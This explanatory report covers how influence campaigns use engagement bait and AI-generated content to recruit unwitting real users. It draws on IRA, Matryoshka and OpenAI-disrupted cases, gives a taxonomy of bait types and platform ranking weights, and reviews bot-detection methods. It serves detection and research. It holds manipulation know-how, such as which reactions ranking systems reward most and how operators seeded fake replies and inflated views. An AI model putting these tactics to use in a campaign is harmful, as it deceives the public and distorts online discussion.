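# Engagement bait in influence campaigns: how real users come to spread synthetic content, and how to detect it

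## How a campaign gets real people to spread its posts

Engagement bait is a social media post written mainly to get reactions, such as likes, comments and shares. It usually asks for them, with lines like "share if you agree" or "what would you do?". Shops and hobby groups post bait every day and do little harm. Bait matters more in an influence campaign, which is an organised effort to shape what people see or discuss online while hiding who is behind it, whether for politics or for money. Each reaction from an ordinary user can carry the campaign's post to people who would never have come across its own accounts.

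One example from May 2026 is "Great British People", a Facebook page that the BBC investigated. Its operator ran it from Sri Lanka but presented it as a Yorkshire page, and posted AI-generated videos against immigration. In some of them, reporters speak of "the overwhelming scale of mass immigration" and ask viewers whether they miss "the Britain we used to know".

An organiser is someone who knowingly plans or runs a campaign. The organiser here starts by making a video with a video generator. A campaign whose text, images, video or personas are largely AI-made is a synthetic campaign. The organiser then publishes the video on the page, which is a seed account, meaning an account, page or channel that organisers control and use to publish or start off a post. The video carries a question about a feeling, so people can answer without checking anything. A viewer in Britain who misses the country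 of their youth types a reply or shares the video with friends. That viewer is an unwitting amplifier, a genuine user who spreads a campaign's post without knowing that a campaign is behind it.

The platform's ranking system, the software that decides which posts to show to whom, then spreads the video further, partly based on the engagement it predicts. In *Inauthentic sharing*, a guideline on how Facebook orders its feed, Meta threatens to reduce the distribution of anyone who artificially boosts engagement to gain distribution. That threat would be pointless if engagement did not increase distribution. The video therefore reaches people who follow neither the page nor the viewer who replied. Some of them answer the question too, which spreads the video again.

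It is hard to tell from outside how much of the audience comes through friends' shares. Another of the page's videos, in which an elderly man cries over his pension, passed 1.3 million views, according to the Sri Lankan newspaper Daily Mirror (2026). That figure includes both people who saw the video straight from the page and people who saw it because a friend shared it. A Norwegian case gives a better view of reactions. Bråthen (2026), in *Utenlandske Facebook-sider sprer innhold om norsk politikk*, mapped 233 foreign-run Facebook pages that post about politics to Norwegians. One of their posts was a question about whether Norway should ban the burka and niqab in public places. The network's posts drew nearly 80 per cent of all reactions in one Norwegian Facebook group. Across the network, posts on Islam, immigration and integration drew the most reactions on average.

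Many of the people who run such pages do it for money. *Hate for profit* (2025), from the think tank Institute for Strategic Dialogue, covers more than 100 pages and groups that a commercial operation in Sri Lanka aimed at the UK. Together they had 1.6 million followers, and their most popular post drew almost 23,000 shares. An influencer behind such pages told reporters that he targets "old people" because they are the ones who dislike immigrants, a remark repeated in DeSmog's *Sri Lankan ‘Grifters’ Pumping Out AI ‘Energy Policy Rage Bait’* (2026). *Inside the Business of Monetizing American Hate From Cambodia* (2026), from the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, describes more than 500 pages with 2.8 million followers, plus 39 websites that pose as US news outlets. *Good Morning Vietspam* (2026), from the fact-checking site Lead Stories, reports a network of over 750 pages that flood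 Belgians with AI-generated stories. Follower totals like these probably overstate the networks' audiences, since they count a person who follows ten of the pages ten times.

Some synthetic campaigns rely on false identities instead of bait. The two operations in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, one Russian and one Iranian, hid behind invented journalists and a think tank. A large audience also doesn't prove that a campaign changed anyone's mind. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but leaves open whether those campaigns change public opinion.

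### The same requests, before generative AI

Campaigns were getting real people to spread their posts before they had generative AI tools. Between 2015 and 2017, the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Russian state-supported organisation in St Petersburg, ran Facebook pages and Instagram accounts where its staff posed as Americans. They made some of their images and copied many that were already popular. The US Senate's intelligence committee obtained the data from the platforms and asked outside researchers to analyse it. In *The Tactics & Tropes of the Internet Research Agency*, DiResta, Shaffer and colleagues counted 81 Facebook pages, about 61,500 posts and 76.5 million engagements, 30.4 million of them shares.

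DiResta and colleagues assumed that the engagement on Facebook came from real Americans, because Facebook gave the committee no data on fake likes or on fake accounts that helped with distribution. That assumption is reasonable but unconfirmed. They were less sure about the 187 million engagements on Instagram, some of which may have come from click farms, businesses that sell reactions.

A second team, Howard, Ganesh and colleagues (2018), in *The IRA, Social Media and Political Polarization in the United States, 2012-2018*, listed the five most shared Facebook posts with the messages that went out beside the image or video:

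| Page | Date of post | Shares | What the message asked of readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| South United | 3 September 2017 | 956,007 | No message, only an image |
| Being Patriotic | 8 September 2016 | 640,390 | Nothing; it set homeless veterans against refugees |
| Blacktivist | 23 November 2016 | 539,012 | To help a video of police violence "go viral" |
| BM | 30 September 2016 | 363,679 | To help another such video "go viral" |
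| Stop A.I. | 23 January 2017 | 312,667 | "Do you want him to do that?!", of Donald Trump and a ban on sharia |

("Stop A.I." was short for Stop All Invaders and had nothing to do with artificial intelligence. DiResta and colleagues date the South United post to March 2016 instead.)

Three of the five messages contain an explicit request or question, but the two most shared posts have none in their text. A prompt is a useful sign of bait, but a campaign can spread widely without one. Many prompts also failed. On the eve of the 2016 election, a long attack on Barack Obama on the page Secured Borders ended with "Do you agree?" and got 4,891 engagements. An Instagram post about Trump and Vladimir Putin that ended with "what's your point?" got 314 likes.

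The questions were often not political. The operation's most liked Instagram post, with 254,179 likes and 6,734 comments, asked followers of a page for Black Americans "What is your color?" The image seems to have originally been an advertisement for a Black-owned leather goods company. Posts like this built an audience that was used to answering. DiResta and colleagues describe the general pattern as building affinity first, with political posts scattered among the friendly ones.

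The IRA asked people for more than reactions. *Hard Questions* (Schrage, 2017) reports that many of the advertisements it bought encouraged people to follow pages, and Facebook estimated that 10 million people in the US saw the advertisements. On Instagram, the operators sometimes offered coupons to people who shared their content. On their pages, they asked followers to send in photographs of protests, hand out fliers, speak at demonstrations, teach self-defence classes, design stickers, write articles and attend rallies. They made these requests to audiences on the left and the right, and most often to Black Americans. Press investigations and US indictments show that some of the appeals worked, and DiResta and colleagues conclude that at least some of the people recruited did not know what role they were playing. They explain that the IRA recruited real Americans because doing so avoided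 the risk of exposure that comes with fake personas.

### Three questions that people run together

People who suspect a viral post usually ask whether "it's a bot". That combines three separate questions, which are whether the account is genuine, whether the activity is coordinated, and whether the person posting knows who is behind it. Answering one of these does little to answer the other two, as four short cases show.

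From June to October 2020, a group in Kosovo used six fake Facebook accounts and a hijacked comedy page to post memes and links to copies of Fox News stories. The group's network is one of 49 studied in *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Appel, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Most people think of influence campaigns this way, as groups of people who knowingly work together through fake accounts.

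That same summer Rally Forge, a US marketing firm working for the nonprofit Turning Point USA, ran fake profiles that impersonated ordinary citizens. Facebook users outside the network reshared its posts millions of times. Their accounts appeared genuine, each acted on their own, and nothing suggests they knew a firm was paying for the opinions they passed on. However, Appel and colleagues count an account as outside a network whenever Meta had not linked it to one, so these reshares may include some from network accounts that Meta missed.

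The Americans who handed out fliers for the IRA had genuine accounts and did not know who was behind the request. They differed from Rally Forge's resharers only in that the IRA's staff coordinated their activity.

In the fourth case, real people knowingly coordinate their activity from genuine accounts. These groups sometimes break a platform's rules together under their own names. Robertson reported in 2021, in *Facebook will treat coordinated rule breakers using real accounts like troll farms*, that Facebook had widened its enforcement to cover such campaigns.

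An analyst who checked only for fake accounts would catch the Kosovo group and Rally Forge's own staff but no one else, while checking only for coordination would put the IRA's volunteers in the same class as the IRA. A check for fake accounts could also flag someone who uses a made-up name and shares a post on impulse, since some platforms' rules count that account as fake even though its owner has coordinated with nobody.

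### What an amplifier may not know

A person who unwittingly shares a synthetic campaign's post may not know that the content is AI-made, that an organiser is behind it, or that any kind of reaction can widen its reach. In practice, some people know one of these things but not the others.

One viewer of the video about "the Britain we used to know" believes the reporter is real. Another sees that the video is synthetic but shares it because the sentiment seems right, not knowing that the page's operator is in Sri Lanka. A "made with AI" label would add nothing for this viewer. A third knows that the video is synthetic and where the operator is, and writes an angry comment to say so, without realising that the ranking system may treat the comment as a reason to show the video to more people. The IRA's audience had only two of these gaps in knowledge, about who was behind the posts and how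 ranking worked, because the photographs and videos it shared were mostly not synthetic.

An unwitting amplifier is someone who spreads a campaign's content without knowing that a campaign is behind it, even if they recognise the content as AI-made. Someone who shares an AI image that a neighbour made as a joke, believing it is real, has spread a fake but is not an unwitting amplifier, because the image was not part of a campaign.

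Starbird, in *Disinformation's spread*, a 2019 essay in *Nature*, calls audiences "willing but unwitting collaborators". They often agree with the message and add arguments of their own, but they do not see the campaign they are helping. She argues that such collaborators may even make up the majority of participants in an effective campaign. She traces the strategy back to Cold War practice, as described by the Czechoslovak defector Lawrence Martin-Bittman, when journalists were the main target. Later research on participatory disinformation, which organisers and ordinary believers produce together, builds on this observation.

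### Why fake accounts became the test

WBGO (2017), a US public radio station, reported that Facebook's vice president for policy, Elliot Schrage, said most of the IRA's advertisements could have stayed up if authentic people had run them. Using a foreign email address or paying with Russian money did not break Facebook's rules. In some cases, the operators had broken only the rule against fake accounts.

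The organic posts were also hard to moderate by content. DiResta and colleagues traced one anti-immigration meme on Internet Research Agency (IRA) pages to a 2014 forum post, presumably by a real American, and noted that IRA material looked largely identical to what sincere people with those opinions shared. A moderator who removed the IRA's posts for their content would have had to remove those people's posts too. Fake accounts gave the company grounds to act without judging anyone's politics.

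In *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, Gleicher (2019), then Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, wrote that most content from manipulation campaigns "isn't provably false" and would be acceptable political talk if authentic audiences shared it. Facebook's general principle was therefore to act on deceptive behaviour. When it found a domestic campaign in which fake accounts were central, it would remove every account directly involved, including authentic ones.

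Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy currently defines inauthentic behaviour as complex deception by a network of inauthentic accounts, pages or groups controlled by the same person or people, with the aim of deceiving Meta or its users or evading enforcement. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is a "particularly sophisticated" form in which false identities are central and the operators use adversarial methods to avoid detection or appear authentic. Meta calls it foreign interference when the operators are in a different country from their audience.

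Appel and colleagues quote an older definition of coordinated inauthentic behaviour, still printed on a Meta security page, in which people work together to sway public debate for a strategic end and rely chiefly on fake accounts. Meta's newer definition replaces fake accounts with false identities and drops the condition that operators mainly seek to manipulate public debate. If the operator of a page like "Great British People" ran it from a personal account in his own name, the case against it would be weak under the older definition, because no fake account is central and the goal may be advertising income. Under the newer one, the page's invented Yorkshire identity could be enough. Meta has also removed the clauses against fake engagement and against deceiving users about how popular content is from this particular policy.

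Both versions of the policy apply to organisers, so a genuine user who answered the question or shared the video violates neither. The current version allows Meta to remove the people who run an operation while leaving uninvolved people and communities in place.

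## Recognising posts written to draw comments, replies and shares

An analyst usually meets a campaign as a single post in a feed, without knowing who runs the account, so the wording is the first thing to go on. Facebook sorted bait by its wording in December 2017, when it began showing such posts to fewer people. Silverman and Huang (2017) wrote in *Fighting Engagement Bait on Facebook* that the company's teams had categorised hundreds of thousands of posts to train a model that detects bait. Facebook named five types: vote, react, share, tag and comment baiting. Staffordshire University's *Facebook, Engagement Baiting, And What Not To Do* (2018) briefly defines each.

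All five involve an explicit request for one action. These types fit prize draws and horoscope pages better than influence campaigns, which often appeal to identity or anger and sometimes make no request. Four more types cover those cases: loyalty tests, provocation, open questions and hashtag challenges.

Real examples exist for most of the nine types. The News Literacy Project's *News Lit Tips* has sample wording for Facebook's five types. *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth* (DiResta and Goldstein, 2024) includes captions from pages full of AI-made images, and 404 Media's *Facebook's Algorithm Is Boosting AI Spam* covers the same kind of page. The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) describes fake celebrity videos from Matryoshka, a Russian network of fake accounts,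 and Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg investigation of the same campaign. Semafor's *Paid actors, AI writing* is about a business that makes videos on divisive US politics.

| Type | Sign that identifies it | Example | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote baiting | Each reaction or reply stands for one side of a choice | "vote for idea A or idea B!" | News Literacy Project |
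| React baiting | A request for a like or emoji to express a mood or a trait | "LIKE this if you're an Aries!" | Silverman and Huang |
| Share baiting | A request to pass the post on, sometimes for a prize | Fake celebrity videos that each end with a call to share | The Insider |
| Tag baiting | A request to name a friend under the post | "tag a friend who would like this!" | News Literacy Project |
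| Comment baiting | A request for a set word, number or mark | "This is my first cake! I will be glad for your marks" | DiResta and Goldstein |
| Loyalty test | A reaction counts as proof of respect or belonging | Advertisements telling people to like a page "If you Respect US Army" | 404 Media |
| Provocation | No request, but a claim or scene that people will want to argue with | Political videos with paid actors that drew 90,000 comments on YouTube | Semafor |
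| Open question | A question that anyone can answer from feeling, in their own words | Whether Norway should ban the burka and niqab in public places | Bråthen |
| Hashtag challenge | A request to make a new post under a shared tag | Calls to join #AllDemocratsAreCriminals | Political Wire |

One post can have several codes. The Matryoshka videos count as provocation because the fake celebrities call Democrats "pedophiles" and "criminals", as share baiting because of the request to share at the end, and as a hashtag challenge because of the tag. A request for a like counts as a loyalty test when ignoring the post would look like disrespect for soldiers, a faith or the country. Provocation is the hardest code to apply because coders have to guess what the writer wanted. Two people should code a sample separately and compare their results. If they often disagree about provocation, they should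 report those posts separately.

The prompt may be outside the caption, so a coder should also read the first few comments and any text in the image, and listen to the video. Facebook extended its checks to comments in November 2018 and to the audio of videos in January 2019, according to later notes on Silverman and Huang's announcement. The coder should save the exact words, because an identical caption on several apparently unrelated pages is better evidence of a campaign than the prompt itself. DiResta and Goldstein found many of their pages by searching for repeated captions.

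### Why prompts work

Some people share a post simply because they are asked to. *The effect of wording on message propagation* (Tan, Lee and Pang, 2014) compared pairs of tweets in which the same person linked to the same web page but worded the tweet differently. Because the author and topic were the same within each pair, this isolated the effect of wording much better than comparing unrelated tweets would. Tweets that explicitly asked people to share them tended to get more retweets.

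That evidence is limited because Twitter users chose their own wording, and someone may have pleaded for retweets only when the news seemed urgent. Wording was also a weak guide to success. People who saw both tweets in a pair could guess the more popular one better than chance, but far from perfectly. In 2014, Twitter still showed tweets mostly in order of time. On today's feeds, the same comparison would combine the effect of people doing what the post asks with the effect of the ranking system then showing it to more people because they did.

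A typical ranking system predicts how likely a particular viewer is to react to a post in each possible way. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + (weight of a share × chance of a share) + …

Some weights are negative. In its analysis of the formula that Twitter published in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute pointed to the high weight on predicted negative feedback, such as a viewer choosing "not interested in this tweet". It also warned that platforms change their weights often, so any published figure needs a date.

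The newest figures are for X (formerly Twitter), which added its working weights to its public code on 13 August 2026, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026). According to that article's headline, copying a post's link was worth 40 likes. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, an X user who interpreted the December 2026 release with help from an AI model, gives 0.708 points for a like, 20 for copying the link, and 20 for a reply if the two accounts follow each other. Citing a file in Twitter's code, New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP) reported that in 2023 a like was worth half a retweet and a reply was worth 27 retweets.

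The Facebook figures are older and come from a leak. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, used internal documents to describe a formula that Facebook introduced in 2018. It gave one point for a like, five for a reshare without text and 30 for a "significant" comment. Converted into likes, the weights compare as follows:

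| Reaction | Facebook, 2018 | Twitter, 2023 | X, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply or comment | 30, if "significant" | 54 | 28, between accounts that follow each other |
| Share | 5, for a reshare without text | 2, for a retweet | 28 for copying the link, 7 for a direct message |

These figures explain why bait so often asks for comments or shares instead of likes. Suppose X predicts that 5 in 100 viewers will like a post and 1 in 100 will copy its link. The likes add about 0.035 points and the copied links add 0.2, nearly six times as much. Predicted negative responses can cancel this gain. Mick puts "not interested" at −55.72 points, so a 1 in 250 chance of that response removes about 0.22 points, almost the whole score.

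Engagement bait can work by provoking anger as well as approval, because an angry reply still counts as a reply. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, a researcher notes that X's model learned in training to treat posts with many likes, replies and retweets as potentially interesting to others. The researcher argues that insults and disinformation benefit because they provoke quick reactions. A study covered by Bonk (2026), in *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, reached a similar conclusion about "ragebait". Facebook, by contrast, cut the weight of its angry reaction to zero in 2020, according to Merrill and Oremus (2021) in the *Washington Post* article *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*.

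X has also started to act against bait. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X updates its engagement bait detection* that in July 2026 X was using its AI system Grok to remove from its revenue-sharing programme accounts that solicit engagement. Mick found labels in the December code for posts that push people to reply, share or click, and a description of a rule that gives posts with the reply label no points for predicted replies. One switch is missing from the public code, so Mick could not confirm that the change was live. If it is, the weights in the table overstate what an obvious request for replies now earns on X.

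### What 125 Facebook pages showed

DiResta and Goldstein's study is the most detailed account of how bait and AI-made images were used together in the early years of image generators. It covers 125 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-made images. The researchers searched for repeated captions in CrowdTangle, a Meta tool that showed public posts and their reactions. They also checked connected pages, such as those that shared each other's posts or ran groups together, and followed up tips from Facebook users who hunted for AI images. As they worked, Facebook began recommending more such pages in their own feeds. They identified AI-made images by errors, such as a statue with three hands, and by long runs of pictures in the same style.

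They sorted the pages into spam, scam and "other creator". Spam pages mostly sent people to websites full of advertisements, often through a link in the first comment. Scam pages sold products that did not exist, sought personal details or were themselves stolen. The third group often posted AI images and did not disclose that they were AI-generated, but showed no clear signs of manipulation.

In April 2024 the pages had a median of 81,000 followers and a mean of 146,681, because a few very large pages raised the mean. Their images reached people hundreds of millions of times. One kitchen picture from a former cooking page had 40 million views in the third quarter of 2023, making it one of Facebook's most viewed posts that quarter. Meta publishes view counts only for the top 20 posts each quarter.

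Many of these viewers did not follow the pages. Meta reported that posts from sources a user had no connection to rose from 8 per cent of feed views in mid-2021 to 24 per cent in the third quarter of 2023. DiResta and Goldstein suspect that Facebook recommended the images because they were likely to draw engagement, but could not examine the ranking system to check.

The captions were appeals for sympathy or praise. "No one ever blessed me" appeared with images of old people, amputees and infants, and "Made it with my own hands" with images of invented craftspeople. The prompts did not have to make sense. An image of Jesus as a crab, worshipped by other crabs and also captioned "Made it with my own hands!", got 209,000 reactions and more than 4,000 comments. Posts with the first-cake caption got over a million interactions between December 2023 and March 2024.

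Some of the audiences were suspect too. Fifty pages had changed their names. One of them, "Life Nature", had been a touring band's page with about 9,400 followers until someone took it over in December 2023 and filled it with AI images. It gained over 300,000 followers within about a week, and its second post under the new name received more than 32,000 likes. DiResta and Goldstein treat such jumps as suspicious, so the likes on such a page do not show how many real people responded.

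Most comments did not address whether the image was AI-made. Many people praised the work, and some congratulated an AI-generated child on an AI-generated painting. A smaller group recognised the images as fake and warned others, sometimes by pasting in a "scam alert" graphic. These comments are good evidence that many commenters were fooled, but they do not show what proportion of people were, because DiResta and Goldstein report no percentages and anyone who spotted a fake and scrolled past left no comment.

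The sample leans towards careless operators because the method depended on visible mistakes and repeated captions. It was mostly in English, and the operators seemed to want money or followers rather than political influence. Image generators have since improved, so an analyst today can expect fewer visible mistakes, such as statues with three hands. Political accounts now use the same tools. The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms* cites a *New York Times* count of at least 304 fake pro-Trump accounts on TikTok alone in 2026.

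### A TikTok challenge planned with ChatGPT

AI can also help an organiser plan how to draw in real people. OpenAI's *Operation “Nine–emdash Line”* (2025) describes a small network of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, used mostly to write posts about the South China Sea, the Philippine president and Hong Kong activists. OpenAI named the operation after China's "nine-dash line" territorial claim and the em dashes in its posts.

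The operators asked ChatGPT how to grow on social media, including how to start a TikTok challenge and get other people to post about #MyImmigrantStory. The hashtag was already long-standing and popular, and OpenAI thinks the operators wanted to reach its existing audience. They had ChatGPT come up with an idea, write the script for a TikTok post and suggest music and pictures. OpenAI's investigators later found the content on TikTok.

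Most of the operation's posts and accounts got little or no engagement, and on X and Instagram the only replies and reposts often came from the operators' other accounts. OpenAI placed the operation in Category 2 of the Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spreads. OpenAI gives no separate figures for the TikTok challenge, so the best available guide to how it did is the low engagement with the operation as a whole. ChatGPT gave the operators a script and a plan within minutes, but it did not give them an audience. Similarly, OpenAI thought that using ChatGPT for research made the network's work more convenient but did not necessarily make the operators more capable.

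An analyst who finds a challenge like this cannot treat everyone using the hashtag as part of the campaign. Most posts under #MyImmigrantStory presumably came from people telling their own stories, and a few came from the campaign. The useful evidence is the first few accounts that framed the hashtag as a challenge, and whether anyone outside that group took it up.

### When the first reactions are fake

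Organisers sometimes supply the first reactions themselves to make a post look like a conversation worth joining. OpenAI's *Operation “Sneer Review”* (2025) describes another operation from China that did this on TikTok and X. A "main" account posted a comment, and a series of other accounts replied to it. The main account often appeared to be new and made for a single post. The operators had used ChatGPT to write both the comment and the replies.

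The operators wrote some comments that praised the closure of the US Agency for International Development and others that criticised it. A thread with both sides looks more like a real argument than one in which everyone agrees. They also wrote dozens of critical comments about a Taiwanese game, then used them as evidence in a long article claiming that the game had received widespread backlash.

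The operation's two TikTok videos had 25,000 likes between them, and its main account on X typically got around 10,000 views per post. OpenAI advises caution about these figures, because it knew that the network had written many of the comments and could not tell how many of the likes and views were real. An outsider could have spotted warning signs in the comments. On TikTok, an account with a Korean name commented in Urdu, and accounts with Thai and Hebrew names commented in English. Genuine users also commonly comment in a language that doesn't match their name, so the mismatch is only a useful sign when many accounts under one post share it.

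View counts are easier to misread than comments because nobody can see who the viewers are. The clips that Matryoshka posted on X before the November 2026 midterms had tens or hundreds of thousands of views each, but almost no likes or reposts. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a clip could reach 200,000 views in its first hour and then gain no more. The Insider had found in September that each of the 16 celebrity videos it examined ended with a call to share, but there was hardly any sign that real people shared the campaign's clips.

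The inflated counts may be aimed at journalists as much as voters. 黃 (2026) reports in *俄羅斯AI假影片干預美國期中選舉*, written for the Taiwanese site Newtalk, that the operators tag the accounts of major news outlets and send fact-checkers large numbers of emails asking them to investigate the claims. These requests are also meant to draw a response, from people whose articles could spread the story further than any bot. A fact-checker who mistakes the view count for public interest may give the clip its first real audience. X had suspended about 80 per cent of the accounts involved, but new ones kept appearing.

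An analyst can test whether views are inflated by recording the view count at regular intervals during the first day and comparing it with the likes, replies and reposts. A count that jumps and then freezes, with almost no reactions, fits the Matryoshka pattern. The accounts that amplify a video may not belong to the people who made it. DFRLab's *Investigation* (2024) found a Chinese bot network amplifying apparently Russian fake videos about the 2024 US election.

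Some fake videos have real audiences. Storm-1516, another Russian operation, was behind videos that falsely accused the Texas Democrat James Talarico of sexual assault, and one post of them had more than 1.3 million views, according to Meduza. Meduza does not report that the views were inflated. Analysts have to check each post separately, even when the same country is behind both operations.

### Innocent posts with the same wording

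Many honest people write in the same way. A charity asks followers to share an appeal, a fan page asks which album is best, and an activist asks people to post under a hashtag. Facebook recognised this problem in 2017, when Silverman and Huang wrote that requests for help, advice or recommendations would not lose reach, and gave missing child reports, fundraising and travel tips as examples.

That exemption helps a coder but does not settle the harder cases. An organiser can disguise bait as an appeal for help, and the "No one ever blessed me" captions came close to doing so. A local campaigner may honestly ask "share if you agree" about a road closure. DiResta and Goldstein found no clear evidence of manipulation even by the pages in their third group, which hid their use of AI. Some of those pages ran political advertisements.

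On most topics, an analyst who removed every post with a prompt to comment, reply or share would mostly remove innocent posts, because ordinary posts heavily outnumber campaign posts. As an invented example, suppose that 1 in 1,000 posts on a topic comes from a campaign, and that 60 per cent of campaign posts contain a prompt but only 5 per cent of ordinary posts do. In a sample of 100,000 posts, 60 campaign posts and 4,995 ordinary posts would contain one, so only about 1 in 84 posts with a prompt would belong to the campaign.

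A prompt is therefore a reason to look further, but it isn't proof on its own. Campaign posts in that example are still about twelve times as common among the prompted posts as in the whole sample, so it makes sense to start with the accounts that use prompts. The analyst should also check some accounts whose posts have no prompt, because the two most shared Facebook posts from Russia's Internet Research Agency contained no request in their text.

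## Checking whether the accounts are fake, and why that is not enough

Once a prompt has drawn an analyst's attention to a post, the next step is to check the accounts behind it. Account-level detection estimates whether a genuine person runs each account. Some fakes are bots, which are accounts run by software. Others are trolls, which people run under false identities to steer a discussion. In 2026, researchers published strong new methods for finding both. These methods cannot settle whether a post belongs to a campaign, because genuine people can do most of the spreading.

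### What a detector examines

Detectors use four kinds of evidence about an account. Profile evidence includes its age, name, picture, description and ratio of followers to accounts followed. Timing evidence includes how often and how regularly it acts. Content evidence includes its wording, links, hashtags and images. Network evidence includes which accounts it follows, replies to and reshares. Botometer, one of the best-known tools, extracts more than 1,000 such features from a Twitter account (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2026, *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*).

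What an account posts tends to be weaker evidence of whether it is fake than the account's history. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) compares the two on 730 test accounts using AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen bot above a randomly chosen human (0.5 is guessing). Among the quarter of accounts that posted least, the account-history detector scored 0.957 and the content detector scored 0.782. The account-history detector did better on busier accounts, reaching 0.996 in the third quarter by number of posts. Quiet accounts are common under viral posts, where many people only leave a like or a short comment.

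An analyst also has to choose the score above which an account counts as a bot. Botometer's scores run from 0 to 1, and *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of how Twitter users respond to fake news, notes that researchers have used cut-offs from 0.25 to 0.76. The study's sample included very active sharers of fake news, and when the researchers checked by hand all 272 accounts that scored above 0.4, they suspected only 11 of being bots. People can miss a well-made bot, but the gap is large enough that an analyst should not treat a high score as proof that an account is a bot.

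A more sensitive detector can also be less fair to unusual people. *MAG-Bot* (2026), a system in which several AI agents audit an account, caught more bots than a single AI auditor but wrongly flagged more institutional accounts and more real people with a narrow online presence. Someone who posts only about immigration could easily fall into the second group, and is also a likely target for a campaign about immigration.

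Reports from users help when several people report the same account. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (2026) describes an experiment in which 80 of 305 accounts (26 per cent) were bots. Among accounts that one participant reported, 47 per cent were bots. The figure rose to 86 per cent for accounts with four reports, although there were only seven of those. Nobody reported 228 of the accounts, and about 38 of those were bots, which is nearly half of all the bots in the experiment.

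### Two newer methods

Ariyarathne and colleagues looked at how an account's behaviour changes over time. They wrote each account's history as a string of symbols, with T for a post, r for a reshare, p for a reply and a dot for a long pause, so that "p.T.r" means a reply, a post and a reshare with pauses between them. They cut the string into segments and measured how much each segment differed from what came before. One of their measures relies on file compression, because two segments with the same pattern take up little extra space when a program compresses them together:

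distance(a, b) = (C(ab) − the smaller of C(a) and C(b)) ÷ the larger of C(a) and C(b)

C is the length after compression, and ab is one segment followed by the other. A distance near 0 means the account is repeating itself, and a distance near 1 means it has changed a lot. Accounts run by real people usually fell in between. Some bots barely changed, while others changed abruptly, possibly because their owners had given them a new purpose.

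The researchers report F1 scores, which combine two measures. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that really are fake, and recall is the share of fakes that the detector flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Their method scored 0.86 on a set of 32,056 bots and 42,773 humans, while Botometer scored 0.92. It outperformed three existing methods on 32 influence campaigns that Twitter had identified, with a mean score of 0.88 against 0.76 for the best of the three. Its scores ranged from 0.71 for a Qatari campaign to 1.00 for one Chinese and one Venezuelan campaign.

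These campaign tests used equal numbers of campaign accounts and ordinary ones, which makes the method look better than it would where campaign accounts are rare. Its average recall was 0.88, so it misjudged about 12 per cent of accounts. If the same error rate applied to 1,000 accounts, only 20 of them from a campaign, the method would flag about 18 of the 20 along with about 118 ordinary accounts. Ariyarathne and colleagues also note that campaigns are harder to detect when they employ real people.

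In *Beyond Content*, Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026) studied trolls' habits on Reddit, using data on 12,064 users from 2015 to 2018, including 99 accounts that Reddit had linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency. For each user, they estimated a "policy", meaning how likely the user was to start a thread, comment, reply or wait, depending on what had just happened to their earlier posts. They then trained a classifier to separate trolls from ordinary users using only these policies, not the text of their posts.

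The best version had a median F1 of 0.949, averaged over trolls and ordinary users, against 0.912 for a classifier that used the text. The gap was much wider after only three actions by each user, when the simplest version scored 0.914 and the text classifier 0.742. Trolls tended to open several threads in quick succession, while newcomers usually began by replying to other people. Trolls were also about twice as likely to post again within a minute (25.2 per cent against 12.8).

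The method consistently missed three of the 99 trolls. These accounts mostly replied to other people, as ordinary users do, and their posts showed no clear sign of state influence. Reddit may have listed them by mistake, or the operators may have used them as cover. Schneider and colleagues recommend sending uncertain cases to an analyst instead of acting on them automatically. Their evidence comes from one operation on one platform, before today's language models, so an analyst should not expect the same scores on a Facebook page in 2026.

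### What these checks were made for

Account checks work best when the harm comes directly from the fake accounts. In sextortion, for example, a criminal uses a false profile to contact the victim, so removing the profile cuts off the contact. Meta (2026) said in December that it had removed over 1.8 million suspected sextortion accounts in three months.

Account checks are also well suited to bought engagement. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes test purchases by the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Latvia. Between September and November 2025, the team published 126 non-political posts from its own 28 fake accounts on seven platforms. It then paid commercial sellers €252 for 17,553 comments, 37,814 likes, 16,025 shares and 27,653 views. The team traced this activity to 30,011 fake accounts and checked how much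 of it remained.

| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Fake engagement still up after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% (the report gives both) |

On average, platforms removed 50.4 per cent of the fake accounts, up from about 13 per cent in 2024. But removing an account does not always remove the engagement it produced. VKontakte, a Russian social network, deleted nearly all the fakes and left most of their engagement in place. Reporting accounts did not help much either. No platform removed more than a quarter of the sample the team reported.

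The test shows what account checks can do when nearly all the activity is fake. The team wrote the posts only to receive bought engagement, so the posts probably had almost no genuine audience. A campaign that draws in real people is much harder to detect with account checks.

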